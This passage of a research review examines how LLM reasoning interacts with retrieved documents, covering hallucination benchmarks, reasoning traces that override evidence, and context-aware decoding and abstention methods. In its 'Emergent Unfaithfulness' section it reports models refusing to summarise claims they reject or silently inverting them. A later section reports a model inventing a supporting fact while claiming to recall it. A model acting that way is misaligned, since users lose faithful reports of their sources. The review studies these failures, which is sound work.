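| Maximum | not tested | not tested | 8.1 | 27.1 |

More reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Sonnet slightly worse, mainly on causal questions. Claude Opus 4.6 also got worse on causal questions, with 20.1% wrong without thinking and 25.2% wrong with it.

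For a causal question, the model usually has to infer something the text doesn't state. If water advances by one row per step, for example, the model must update the map several times to determine which tiles are still passable. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model more opportunities to invent a plausible but wrong intermediate state, and then to reason from that state instead of from the description. They didn't examine the traces to test this.

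The paper's results for individual levels narrow down where thinking increased errors. On the six hardest of the nine causal levels, both Claude models did slightly better with thinking. Sonnet's average error rate was about 28% with thinking and 30% without. The overall increase must therefore come from the three easier levels, which involve crossing a fire, escaping a flood and choosing between paths. On the flood level, the paper reports no errors for Sonnet and Opus, apparently without thinking, but a 43.3% error rate for o3, a reasoning model. So thinking seems to have made the Claude models get questions wrong that they could already answer directly, as it did for Qwen3 on some questions it answered from memory.

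A correct rule in the prompt didn't always help either. In one level, a notice board accurately described how the gates worked, but Opus 4.6 got 42.0% wrong with the board and 28.4% wrong without it. With thinking, it got 46.1% wrong with the board and 27.8% wrong without it, so reasoning didn't help the model apply the rule.

### Which document questions gain from reasoning

Longer reasoning helps most when the answer is in the text but takes several steps to extract. It also seems to help when the search returns the wrong pages or the question contains a mistake. It adds little to a simple lookup, and there is no consistent evidence that it makes summaries more faithful or helps models get better at abstaining.

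The clearest gains come from the other two parts of *HalluWorld*. Questions about chess positions require a model to trace which pieces attack or defend each other, or to follow a long list of moves. GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of them wrong without reasoning and 0.3% with it. Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 39.7% to 19.8%. When the prompt also contained a second description of the board with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's error rate with reasoning rose to 4.0%, so it usually, but not always, worked from the correct board.

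In the third part, which is closer to office work, the model reads up to 60,000 characters of terminal commands and output and answers questions about what happened. Sonnet's error rate fell steadily, from 20.8% without reasoning to 13.8% with maximum reasoning. GPT-5.5's fell from 13.6% to 5.1% at low effort and 3.4% at high effort, so most of its improvement came with low effort. GPT-5.4 wrote these questions and their answers while reasoning at high effort, which may favour models that reason in a similar way.

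The exception was questions whose correct answer was that the record didn't settle the matter. GPT-5.5 answered 80.8% of these correctly without reasoning, 76.9% to 78.6% at three of the reasoning levels, and 84.3% at high effort. There were about 105 such questions, so four percentage points is about four questions. Sonnet answered 58.7% correctly without reasoning and 61.5% to 64.4% with it. An assistant that has the sentence about Schedule B but not the schedule itself would probably gain little from reasoning longer.

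*IRB* automatically generates ordinary factual questions from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source, and uses the cited pages as the documents. Do and colleagues gave models 1,000 of these questions, first without documents and then with the top five pages from a search. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reason before answering, while the two GPT-4.1 models don't. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

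| Situation | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, no documents | 28.3 | 39.4 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| One fact, with documents | 82.5 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Two facts to combine, with documents | 66.9 | 71.0 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Model had the answer, search missed the right pages | 68.9 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 88.2 |
| False premise, with documents | 2.8 | 50.5 | 1.5 | 35.0 |

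On single-fact questions, supplying documents almost eliminated GPT-5's lead. A company that uses its assistant only to look up vacation limits would gain more from better search than from a reasoning model, and Do and colleagues make the same recommendation.

The evidence on combining facts is limited because only 62 questions required it. GPT-5's lead amounts to two or three questions, and the two small models tied. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 73.4%, far above the 54.8% for the open non-reasoning model Llama 3.3 70B, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the gap may not come from reasoning. The customs questions about amendments also require several facts, but every model in that study ran with reasoning on, so there is no comparison without it.

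The advantage was much larger when the search failed. Irrelevant pages sometimes misled the models on questions they could answer from memory, but this was less common with the reasoning models. The reasoning models also gave fewer wrong answers overall after a failed search: 18.1% for GPT-5 against 31.0% for GPT-4.1, and 15.4% against 35.3% for the small models. These rates include the false-premise questions, which account for some of the difference.

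The program creates false premises by changing a detail in the question, such as a name, date or country. For example, one question asks which geological formation in Peru contains a certain fossil, although the source gives a different country. A user's question can have the same problem, such as asking why the vacation limit is still five days when it has changed. The prompt allowed models to reply "False premise question", but GPT-4.1 almost never did so when it should have. GPT-5 did so about half the time. Reasoning isn't enough by itself, since gpt-oss-120b also reasons but gave the correct reply only 14.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 39.5% without documents, but mainly because it tended to say that any question had a false premise.

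Like Vectara's, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways. *HalluWorld* changed the reasoning setting within a single model, so its gains on long records are better evidence of what reasoning adds than the *IRB* results on failed searches and false premises.

Reasoning also didn't prevent additional documents from leading to more wrong answers. When Do and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents, GPT-4.1 mini and the reasoning model GPT-5 mini both declined less often, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

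## When the reasoning itself argues against the document

A model that reasons before it answers can draw on its reasoning trace as well as the document and its parametric memory. The trace may contain quotations from the document, facts recalled from training, and mistakes, and the model can copy any of them into its answer. Suppose a passage places BMW's head office in Hamburg, and the trace ends with "the passage looks outdated, so Munich". The model can then copy "Munich" from the trace instead of retrieving it from its weights. Models already tend to keep a remembered answer when it appears somewhere in the prompt, and a trace can add that answer to the text the model is working from.

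### A trace from one document, an answer from another

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, measured what happens when the trace and the document support different answers. They created the conflicts in three steps.

1. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, along with the paragraphs that contain the answer. A language model proposed a false answer of the same type, and the researchers substituted it for the true one throughout the paragraphs. They kept a pair of versions only if the same language model could extract the expected answer from each. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

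2. Each tested model wrote one trace from the original version and one from the edited version. The researchers kept the pairs in which each trace stated the answer of its own version and not the other answer.

3. They then crossed the two. The model had to answer with the original paragraphs and the trace from the edited ones, or the reverse.

In the paper's example, the answer is the birthplace of the television host Jimmy Fallon. Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, reads a passage edited to give a different birthplace and writes a reasoning trace that concludes with the false one. The researchers then restore the original passage and ask for the answer in two ways. In the first, called continuation, the prompt contains the question and the original passage, the trace fills the model's thinking block, and the model writes only a short answer. Gemma repeats the false birthplace. In the second,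 a separate answer call, a new request contains the question, the trace and the original passage, in that order, with thinking switched off. Gemma then gives the birthplace stated in the original passage.

The same thing happened in most of the conflicts. The table shows the percentage of the time that each of three models gave the answer in the current evidence.

| Model | HotpotQA: continuation | Separate call | MuSiQue: continuation | Separate call |
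|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

When gpt-oss-20b continued from its trace on HotpotQA, it repeated the trace's outdated answer in 69.4% of conflicts. Larger models did only slightly better. On the HotpotQA pairs common to all four tested sizes of Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the evidence in 8.7% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 21.4%.

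A common way to test how much a model relies on its trace is to delete the trace and see whether accuracy falls. That test would not have revealed the difference between the two setups. When trace and evidence agreed, deleting the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on HotpotQA by 4.7 points in both setups. A model can benefit equally from its trace in two setups and still follow a wrong trace far more often in one of them.

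### Why the position of the trace matters

Continuation and the separate call differ in where the trace sits, which text comes last, and what the instruction asks for. Li and colleagues changed only the order in the separate call, putting the trace after the evidence. On HotpotQA, Gemma's evidence-following rate fell from 74.2% to 37.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 60.1% to 28.8%, so much of the effect in these two models comes from which text is closest to the answer. For gpt-oss-20b the rate fell only from 78.0% to 70.8%, so the thinking block or the instruction must matter more for that model.

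The researchers also tried labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning. With this label, the models followed the evidence 3 to 8 points more. If models defended a conclusion because it was theirs, the label should have had the opposite effect. This is some evidence, at least for these three models, that commitment to an earlier answer doesn't explain such results.

In another experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-14B to check each step of its reasoning against the evidence and to answer from the evidence if the two disagreed. It followed the evidence in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts, against 14.1% without the instruction. But the reasoning trace was already complete and the model went straight to a short answer, so it had nowhere to do the checking. The result shows that such an instruction doesn't help at that point, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model receives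 the instruction before it starts to reason.

When the model could reason again, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the current evidence in 86.6% of conflicts, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning on the same passages. So the model did use the document when it reasoned afresh, and the failure came from reusing a conclusion it had reached before it saw that document.

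### What the last line carries

To find out which part of a trace the answer depends on, the researchers gave two Qwen3 models every paragraph for each question, relevant or not, along with different parts of their traces. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Text supplied with the evidence | HotpotQA: 4B | 14B | MuSiQue: 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
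| Whole trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Last line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except the last line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| No trace | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Trace from another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The last line alone did almost as well as the whole trace, and Li and colleagues conclude that it provides most of the trace's benefit. That seems right for the 4B model on HotpotQA, where the rest of the trace added almost nothing. The 14B model, however, kept about two-thirds of the benefit without the last line, probably because its earlier lines also state the answer or enough of it to work out the rest.

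The bottom row is more alarming because a trace from an unrelated question cut the 4B model's score to 7.2%, even with every relevant paragraph in the prompt. That is lower than the 13.3% it scored with no trace and no evidence. In a subtler version of this test, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. This made between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers wrong across four sizes of Qwen3.

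These traces were short. Qwen3-14B's averaged 68 tokens on the HotpotQA conflict pairs, and gpt-oss-20b ran at low reasoning effort. In a trace of several thousand tokens, a model might return to the document many times before reaching a conclusion, and this study can't show how reliably its answer would then follow the trace's last line.

### Evidence before and after the trace

If the answer mostly repeats the reasoning trace's conclusion, good evidence should help more before the model writes that conclusion than after. Li and colleagues tested this by removing irrelevant paragraphs at different stages. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of questions correctly when it had all the paragraphs for both reasoning and answering. Removing the irrelevant paragraphs after it reasoned but before it answered raised accuracy to 39.5%, and removing them before it reasoned raised accuracy to 47.0%.

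The difference was larger when the trace came from paragraphs that lacked the answer. The researchers took 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had failed in this way under both setups. Adding the right paragraphs but continuing from the old trace fixed 4.1% of the failures, while writing a new trace from those paragraphs fixed 49.8%.

An assistant at the tile company could have this problem if it searched more than once. Suppose it finds the old handbook, concludes that the answer is "five days", and only then retrieves the new one. The correct text is now in the prompt, but if the assistant answers without reasoning again, it will probably still say five. In an ordinary product that searches only once, the document arrives before the reasoning starts, so the error won't arise this way. A misreading or a remembered fact could still lead to a wrong conclusion in the trace, and the assistant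 would be just as unlikely to correct it in the final answer.

### A stale conclusion is not a memory

Li and colleagues' main result is about outdated conclusions, and most of it doesn't depend on what the models learned in training. The two directions of the crossing make this fairly clear. In one, the trace contains the false answer and the evidence contains the original one, which the model may also remember. gpt-oss-20b, continuing from its trace on HotpotQA, followed the false trace in 61.7% of these cases, though it should have had little trouble rejecting it if it were relying on memory.

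In the reverse case, the trace states the original answer and the passage has been edited to support a false one. The model followed the trace in 77.1% of cases, 15 points more often than in the first case. The model's memory of the original answer could explain the difference, but the edited passage may also contain leftover clues to that answer, as name-swapped passages often do.

Memory may matter more in a stronger model. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro using only the separate call and 149 HotpotQA pairs. It followed the trace in 16.1% of cases when the trace was false and 54.4% when the trace stated the original answer. The gap was 38 points, compared with 13 for gpt-oss-20b in the same setup. HotpotQA comes from Wikipedia, so a large model could easily know many of the answers. Leftover clues affect both models, though each was tested on its own selection of pairs. The difference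 between the two gaps hints that the trace and memory reinforce each other.

### Reasoning that overrides the source

A model's reasoning can also contradict the document it was given. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* using summaries, because a summary should report what the source claims even if the claim is false.

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, which average 264 words. Each document presents a claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair have the same wording and structure, except that one contains a claim that models accept and the other a claim that they reject. The subjects include health misinformation, social bias, false facts, wrong mathematics, and political and moral questions on which models should have no firm belief.

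A second language model sorted the summaries into eight kinds of response. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is

FaithGap = faithful share (accepted claims) − faithful share (rejected claims)

When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B summarised directly, 69.6% of its summaries of claims it rejected were faithful, 26.1 points below the rate for claims it accepted. When the prompt asked it to reason first, the faithful share fell to 54.3% and the gap grew to 40.7 points. Adding each gap to its faithful share gives the rate for accepted claims, which barely changed, from 95.7% to 95.0%. The loss of faithfulness was therefore almost entirely in summaries of documents Llama disagreed with.

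Zahraei and colleagues also classified the reasoning of three stronger models. In a silent override, the model reasons about the structure or style of the summary and never mentions whether the claim is true, but changes the claim in the summary. This was GPT-4o's most common failure. In a rationalized override, the model argues in its reasoning that the source is misinformation and then declines to report it. The reasoning contains no sign of a silent override, so a reader has to compare the summary with the source to catch one. A rationalized override is visible in the reasoning, but it looks like responsible caution, so a reader may miss that the model has stopped doing the task.

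Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced rationalized overrides in 65.1% of its reasoning. With reasoning, its faithful share fell from 66.7% to 10.3% on rejected claims and from 99.0% to 42.4% on accepted claims, so its problem was wider than Llama's. It often treated the documents as parody or thought experiments. This suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had invented the studies, but a summary could have mentioned it and still reported the claim. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful in 81.3% of cases, so reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model.

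Parametric memory is only part of the explanation. Models' objections did depend on a firmly learned position, since every model summarised the political and moral texts faithfully at least 86.6% of the time without reasoning. But training in what to avoid saying also mattered. Tulu-3 70B, an open model with published intermediate versions, summarised 90.9% of the safety-related texts faithfully after training on example responses, but only 36.3% after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers suggest that such training penalises faithful summaries of harmful claims. It is unlikely to have changed the model's stored knowledge of health or science.

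The test used ordinary models prompted to reason, with one summary per document. It can't show how models behave when they are trained to reason at length, or whether more reasoning would make the problem worse.

### Overrides a developer might defend

Every departure from the source counts as a failure in the faithful share, though some are easier to justify than others. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a pamphlet that says a study confirmed that antibiotics cure colds.

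| Response | Possible summary | Score in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Separate disclaimer | "The pamphlet says a study confirmed that antibiotics cure colds. Note that this is false." | Faithful |
| Weaker wording | "The pamphlet claims that antibiotics cure colds." | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this pamphlet." | Unfaithful |
| Silent inversion | "The pamphlet says that antibiotics do not cure colds." | Unfaithful |

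The disclaimer is the easiest to defend, because the reader learns both what the pamphlet says and that it is wrong. A developer of a public health chatbot might also defend a refusal, which is unhelpful but gives nobody a false idea of the pamphlet. Weaker wording is harder to judge. Journalists routinely write "claims" for statements they can't confirm, but readers of the summary then can't tell how certain the source sounded.

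Silently reversing the pamphlet's claim is much harder to defend, even though the resulting statement about antibiotics is true. A pharmacist who asks for the summary to check the pamphlet for errors would conclude that it has none.

Some of the failures behind Llama's 15-point drop may have been refusals or weaker wordings, so the drop doesn't mean that 15 more summaries in 100 misled their readers. But training can shift a model towards silent inversions, the worst kind of failure. On safety-related texts, Tulu's silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9% after preference training, while its weaker wordings rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

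### Reading a trace to find the source of an answer

Developers often read a model's reasoning to learn why it followed or ignored a document. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether the reasoning changes when the answer does. The study ran eight model setups on 200 PopQA questions, each paired with a false document. Two of the models appeared both with and without a thinking mode.

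For the 100 least-known subjects, each model answered under two prompts, one that showed its earlier answer and then the contradicting document, and one that told it to answer from its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model gave the document's answer under one prompt and the correct answer under the other. Jeripity Venkata converted the two explanations in each case into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured their similarity. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions.

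The published example uses a false document that calls Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, a politician. Under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that he was an astronomer, co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965, and taught guitar. In one response it then allowed that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim. A reader could not have predicted from the three facts which conclusion it would reach.

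The similarity score overstates how alike the explanations are for this purpose. Before comparing them, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that name a source, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". Two opposite arguments about the same astronomer will also share most of their vocabulary. The result does show that the factual part of an explanation is mostly a list of what the model knows about the subject, and that this list stays much the same whichever source the answer follows.

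Words that name a source are more informative, but not fully reliable. When models followed the false document, a program flagged between 3.6% and 15.2% of their explanations, depending on the model, for claiming independent knowledge of the false answer. About 40% of these flags were wrong, so the real rates are lower. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate. Told that The Hague is in Douglas County, it wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. No such village exists. The model invented it to fit the document, but a reader would think it had remembered a fact that supported the document.

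Of the eight models, only GPT-4o gave explanations that changed with its answers. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, it cited specific facts when the prompt showed its earlier answer and then the document, and said it didn't know when told to use its own knowledge. The finding is based on only 12 pairs, and some of the other models had even fewer.

Hidden thinking may reveal more than the explanation shown to the user. In the three setups where it was visible, the thinking behind opposite answers had a similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.787 for the displayed explanations. Nearly all the difference came from Gemini. Jeripity Venkata also cites a test by Yüksel and colleagues in which twelve reasoning models acknowledged a planted influence 87.5% of the time in their thinking text but only 28.6% of the time in the displayed text.

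The conclusion of a trace predicts the answer. Among 2,263 responses that followed the false document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one in which the reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the answer repeats the last line of the reasoning. A reader can therefore use a trace to see what the model decided, but should be careful about using it to see why. Changing the document and asking again is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on the document.

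### The same questions about an invented world

If memory often displaced reasoning, a model working on an altered document should frequently give the answer that was true of the original. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested for this using 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, with twelve questions about each. They made ten invented versions of every text, changing the people, places, dates and numbers but keeping the sentences otherwise the same, along with the steps needed for each answer. Rules kept the texts coherent, so that casualties still added up to their total and events stayed in order.

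One invented text describes a country called Velanthor, liberated in 1938, whose current government took office in 1949. To answer how many years passed between the two events, the model has to find both dates and subtract, as it would for the real country, but it can't have learned the answer in training.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the details. Over all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which nearly doubled its error rate. Familiar content makes a document easier to reason about, which supports the view that models draw on memory even when told to use only the document.

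It is less clear whether the help comes from remembered facts. Invented names may be harder to process because a model has never seen them used and has to build them from unusual pieces. The researchers tested one version of the memory explanation with OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is open, and found no larger drop for texts whose names appeared more often in that data.

To test whether models skip the reasoning and recall an answer, Tighidet and colleagues counted how many of the models' wrong answers on invented texts matched the real-world answer. They report rates of 1.0% to 3.2% for the reasoning questions. These rates understate recall's share of the errors, because the averages appear to include questions that the model never got wrong, counted as zero. Claude's 2.0% is an average over 300 questions, so its rates for the individual questions add up to about six. With ten invented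 versions of each question, that could mean 6 to 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers were recalled, or 2% to 19%. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models. Most errors were therefore something other than recall.

A text about Velanthor does not prompt a model to recall anything, so a lack of recalled answers proves little. The researchers therefore tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. The rates stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%. By the same calculation, at most 28% of Claude's errors could be recalled answers. In the customs study, too, only about a twentieth of the failures with full documents involved a remembered value or a conflicting date.

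Texts that mixed real and invented details created more chances for conflict with the models' memory. Six of the seven models tested did worst when between half and four-fifths of the details had changed, but they scored less than one point higher when every detail had. Conflict with memory seems to have lowered scores only slightly beyond the effect of unfamiliar content.

*MemoReason* is therefore evidence against the idea that memory usually replaces reasoning, at least for questions with a definite answer in a short, neutral text. It doesn't contradict *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, where the task was to repeat claims from the documents that models have learned to reject. Models have much less reason to reject a changed launch date. In the main *MemoReason* runs, models were also told to give only the answer, and the gpt-oss models were set to low reasoning effort, so these runs mostly test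 fairly short reasoning.

A smaller experiment varied the effort for gpt-oss-20b. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Real texts | Invented texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 94.3 | 89.9 | 4.4 |
| High | 92.7 | 88.3 | 4.4 |

Medium effort improved both scores, but high effort reversed part of the gain. The difference between real and invented texts didn't shrink at either level, and its slight growth could be chance. If longer reasoning had made the model rely more on the text and less on what it already knew, the score on invented texts should have risen closer to the score on real ones.

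## Methods that make the answer depend on the document

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a model work from the document, so researchers have also tried to control which source its answer comes from. The easiest ways are to tell the model to use only the document, tell it to abstain if the document doesn't contain the answer, or ask for the final answer in a separate call. Other methods change how the model picks its tokens, filter its answers afterwards, or retrain it.

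### Amplifying the document's effect

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which needs no training. For every token, the model computes one set of logits from the prompt with the document and another from the same prompt without it. CAD then combines them:

adjusted logit = (1 + a) × (logit with the document) − a × (logit without it)

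The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and at a = 0 the model answers as usual. The adjustment raises the scores of tokens that the document made more likely and lowers the scores of tokens that were already likely without it.

Suppose the prompt contains the invented sentence that places BMW's head office in Hamburg. The calculation below uses made-up logits and a = 0.5.

| Answer | With the document | Without it | Adjusted logit |
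|---|---|---|---|
| Munich (memory) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| Hamburg (document) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.45 |

Without the adjustment, Munich is about 1.2 (e^0.2) times as likely as Hamburg. With it, Hamburg is about 2.6 (e^0.95) times as likely as Munich.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD at a = 1 on NQ-Swap, Longpre and colleagues' set of questions with names swapped in the passages. LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model without instruction tuning, gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. FLAN-T5 11B, which Google had tuned to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the unaltered passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5% with CAD, while LLaMA's rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. Part of LLaMA's gain on the altered passages may therefore have had little to do with the conflict between the passage and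 what the model learned in training.

CAD runs the model twice for every token, which can nearly double the computation. It also requires the model's logits, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide in full.

### When the document is wrong or adds nothing

The formula is the same whether or not the document is right. If the Hamburg sentence is a mistake, CAD turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

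CAD can also produce a wrong answer when the document and the model's memory agree on the right one. Suppose the document says that BMW's head office is in Munich and mentions a warehouse in Hamburg. The model had already learned where the head office is, so Munich's logit is 10 with or without the document. Hamburg's logit is 7 with the document and 3 without it. At a = 1, Munich stays at 10 while Hamburg rises to 2 × 7 − 3 = 11, so the model answers Hamburg.

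In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that such damage could be severe. Their version sets *a* separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the document. The divergence here runs from 0 to 1, so a document that barely changes the probabilities leads to almost no adjustment. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in percent.

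| Test set | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered passages) | 47.8 | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 36.0 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 85.7 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| PopQA | 80.5 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| HotpotQA | 51.4 | 39.5 | 50.5 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 52.2 | 26.6 | 53.0 |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage but keeps only about half of CAD's gain on altered passages. It averages 62.5% over the six sets, against 60.4% for ordinary decoding, and all of that gain comes from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, the average falls from 62.9% to 62.6%. A company whose documents rarely contradict the model's memory would therefore gain little from it.

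### Choosing a source for each token

A comparison from 2026 uses somewhat newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Ministral 3 8B. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested CAD, AdaCAD, a related method called CoCoA, and their own method, NWCAD. For each token, NWCAD follows three rules:

1. If the probabilities with and without the document are similar, and the top token without the document leads the runner-up by at least 30 percentage points, use the logits without the document.
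2. Otherwise, if the top token with the document leads by at least 5 points, use the logits with the document.
3. Otherwise, combine the two sets with CoCoA.

NWCAD used CoCoA for only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a small test, it performed about as well without CoCoA, so most of its benefit came from choosing one source rather than blending the two.

In this comparison, CAD scored below ordinary reading of the document on nine of the ten test sets, for all three models, when a language model graded the answers by meaning. It helped only on NQ-Swap, where it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 62.2% to 64.0% and the 70B model from 64.8% to 71.0%. Both gains are far smaller than LLaMA-30B's in 2023.

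NWCAD beat ordinary reading by an average of about 1 point for the two small models and 4 points for the 70B model. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to gain about 13 points under exact-match grading, but most of that gain probably reflects answers worded more like the reference. Tao and Agrawal chose the thresholds using some of the Llama 8B test questions, which may favour their method.

Despite the "no-worse" in its name, NWCAD is certain to keep the model's original answer only if the first rule applies at every token. The researchers tested this on questions that the model could already answer, paired with passages containing a near miss. For example, a model correctly answered that the US normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979, but changed its answer to 1978 when given a passage about the announcement made that year. The paper's tables give both 79.4% and 89.4% as the share of such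 answers that NWCAD kept correct for Llama 3.1 8B. The lower figure fits the paper's remark that the later rules can reduce accuracy on these passages. If the lower figure is correct, the model still got about one in five of these questions wrong when given a near miss.

### Abstaining when an answer looks doubtful

A system can also leave the model's answer alone and decide whether to show it. An obvious rule would be to abstain whenever the document is insufficient, but models answer many of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence:

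1. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the text sufficient or insufficient. It reads 1,600 tokens at a time, and one sufficient chunk makes the whole text count as sufficient.
2. The answering model rates its confidence. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For closed models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each.
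3. A logistic regression, fitted to earlier answers that graders have marked, combines the two signals into an estimated risk of hallucination.
4. The system abstains if the risk is above a threshold that the developer chooses.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. At about 70% coverage on HotpotQA, the sufficiency label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by more than 5 points compared with using confidence alone. That means three or four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10 points on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. The label did not improve Gemma's selective accuracy on Musique, where the model's overall accuracy was 18.4%.

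The open-model version takes at least 25 calls per question, or 120 if the model judges each sample five times. FLAMe's labels were correct for only 87.8% of the researchers' hand-labelled examples. Reading in chunks may cause some of its errors, since two facts needed to answer a question could end up in different chunks.

Selective answering doesn't handle knowledge conflicts. The passage about Hamburg is sufficient to answer the question, and a model that firmly remembers Munich will be confident, so both signals favour showing the wrong answer. A developer would also need to check whether the answer agrees with the passage.

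Joren and colleagues also tried to teach models to abstain by training them on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more than they abstained. Some versions of Mistral abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

### Why repeated samples share an error

Comparing several sampled answers is a good way to catch a guessed birthday, because the guesses vary. The method works badly for a firmly remembered falsehood, because every sample comes from the same weights and prompt. If the model has a 90% chance of answering Munich despite the passage, about nine of ten samples will be Munich, and Munich will almost certainly win a majority vote. Agreement among samples shows how likely the model is to give an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

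*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. As models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, but self-consistent errors stay as common or become more so. All four types of detection method in the study were poor at detecting them. Different models often make different self-consistent errors, so the researchers added information from a second model's hidden states, which improved detection in three model families. Two models that learned the same outdated fact could still give the same wrong answer.

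With a document in the prompt, a checker can pick the sample that the text supports instead of the most common one. Suppose the document's answer is Hamburg. If each sample has a 10% chance of being Hamburg, the chance that at least one of ten is Hamburg is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A reliable checker would find that sample even if the other nine agree on a different answer. But if the chance per sample is only 1%, ten samples include Hamburg less than 10% of the time. When none of them is Hamburg, the checker can reject them all but can't supply the correct answer, so the system should abstain. At a temperature of zero, the samples are practically identical, so extra ones are useless.

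This filter requires ten answers and up to ten checks per question. It would probably help most with errors caused by misreadings or weakly memorized facts, but direct measurements of how well it handles knowledge conflicts are hard to find.

### Checking each claim against a quotation

A long answer can contain both supported and invented claims, so checking each claim separately is more informative than accepting or rejecting the whole answer. A claim-by-claim check splits the draft into statements, finds a passage for each, and asks a model whether the passage supports the statement. The system then removes or rewrites the statements that fail. If the model must quote the passage word for word, an ordinary program can catch invented quotations by searching for them in the document, which takes very little computation. Deciding whether a genuine quotation supports the claim still requires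 judgment.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, compared such a judge with human annotators. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and two annotators assessed whether the cited documents supported the claims in 500 reasoning traces on questions from MuSiQue. The model's verdicts matched theirs 91.6% of the time. However, the annotators found unsupported claims in 108 traces, and the model passed 25 of those, nearly a quarter. It wrongly rejected only 17 of the other 392. A product with a similar checker would catch most unsupported claims but should not present the claims that pass as verified.

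"Five days" would still pass a claim check if the passage came from the tile company's old handbook. An answer that leaves out the exception for part-time staff can also pass every check, because none of its claims are false.

### Comparing remembered facts with the text

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulRAG* that forcing a model not to rely on its memory makes it read passages less accurately. Using questions with altered passages, they counted how often the model wrongly answered from memory and how often it misread the passage. The table gives both error rates in percent.

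| Method | MuSiQue: kept memory | Misread | SQuAD: kept memory | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
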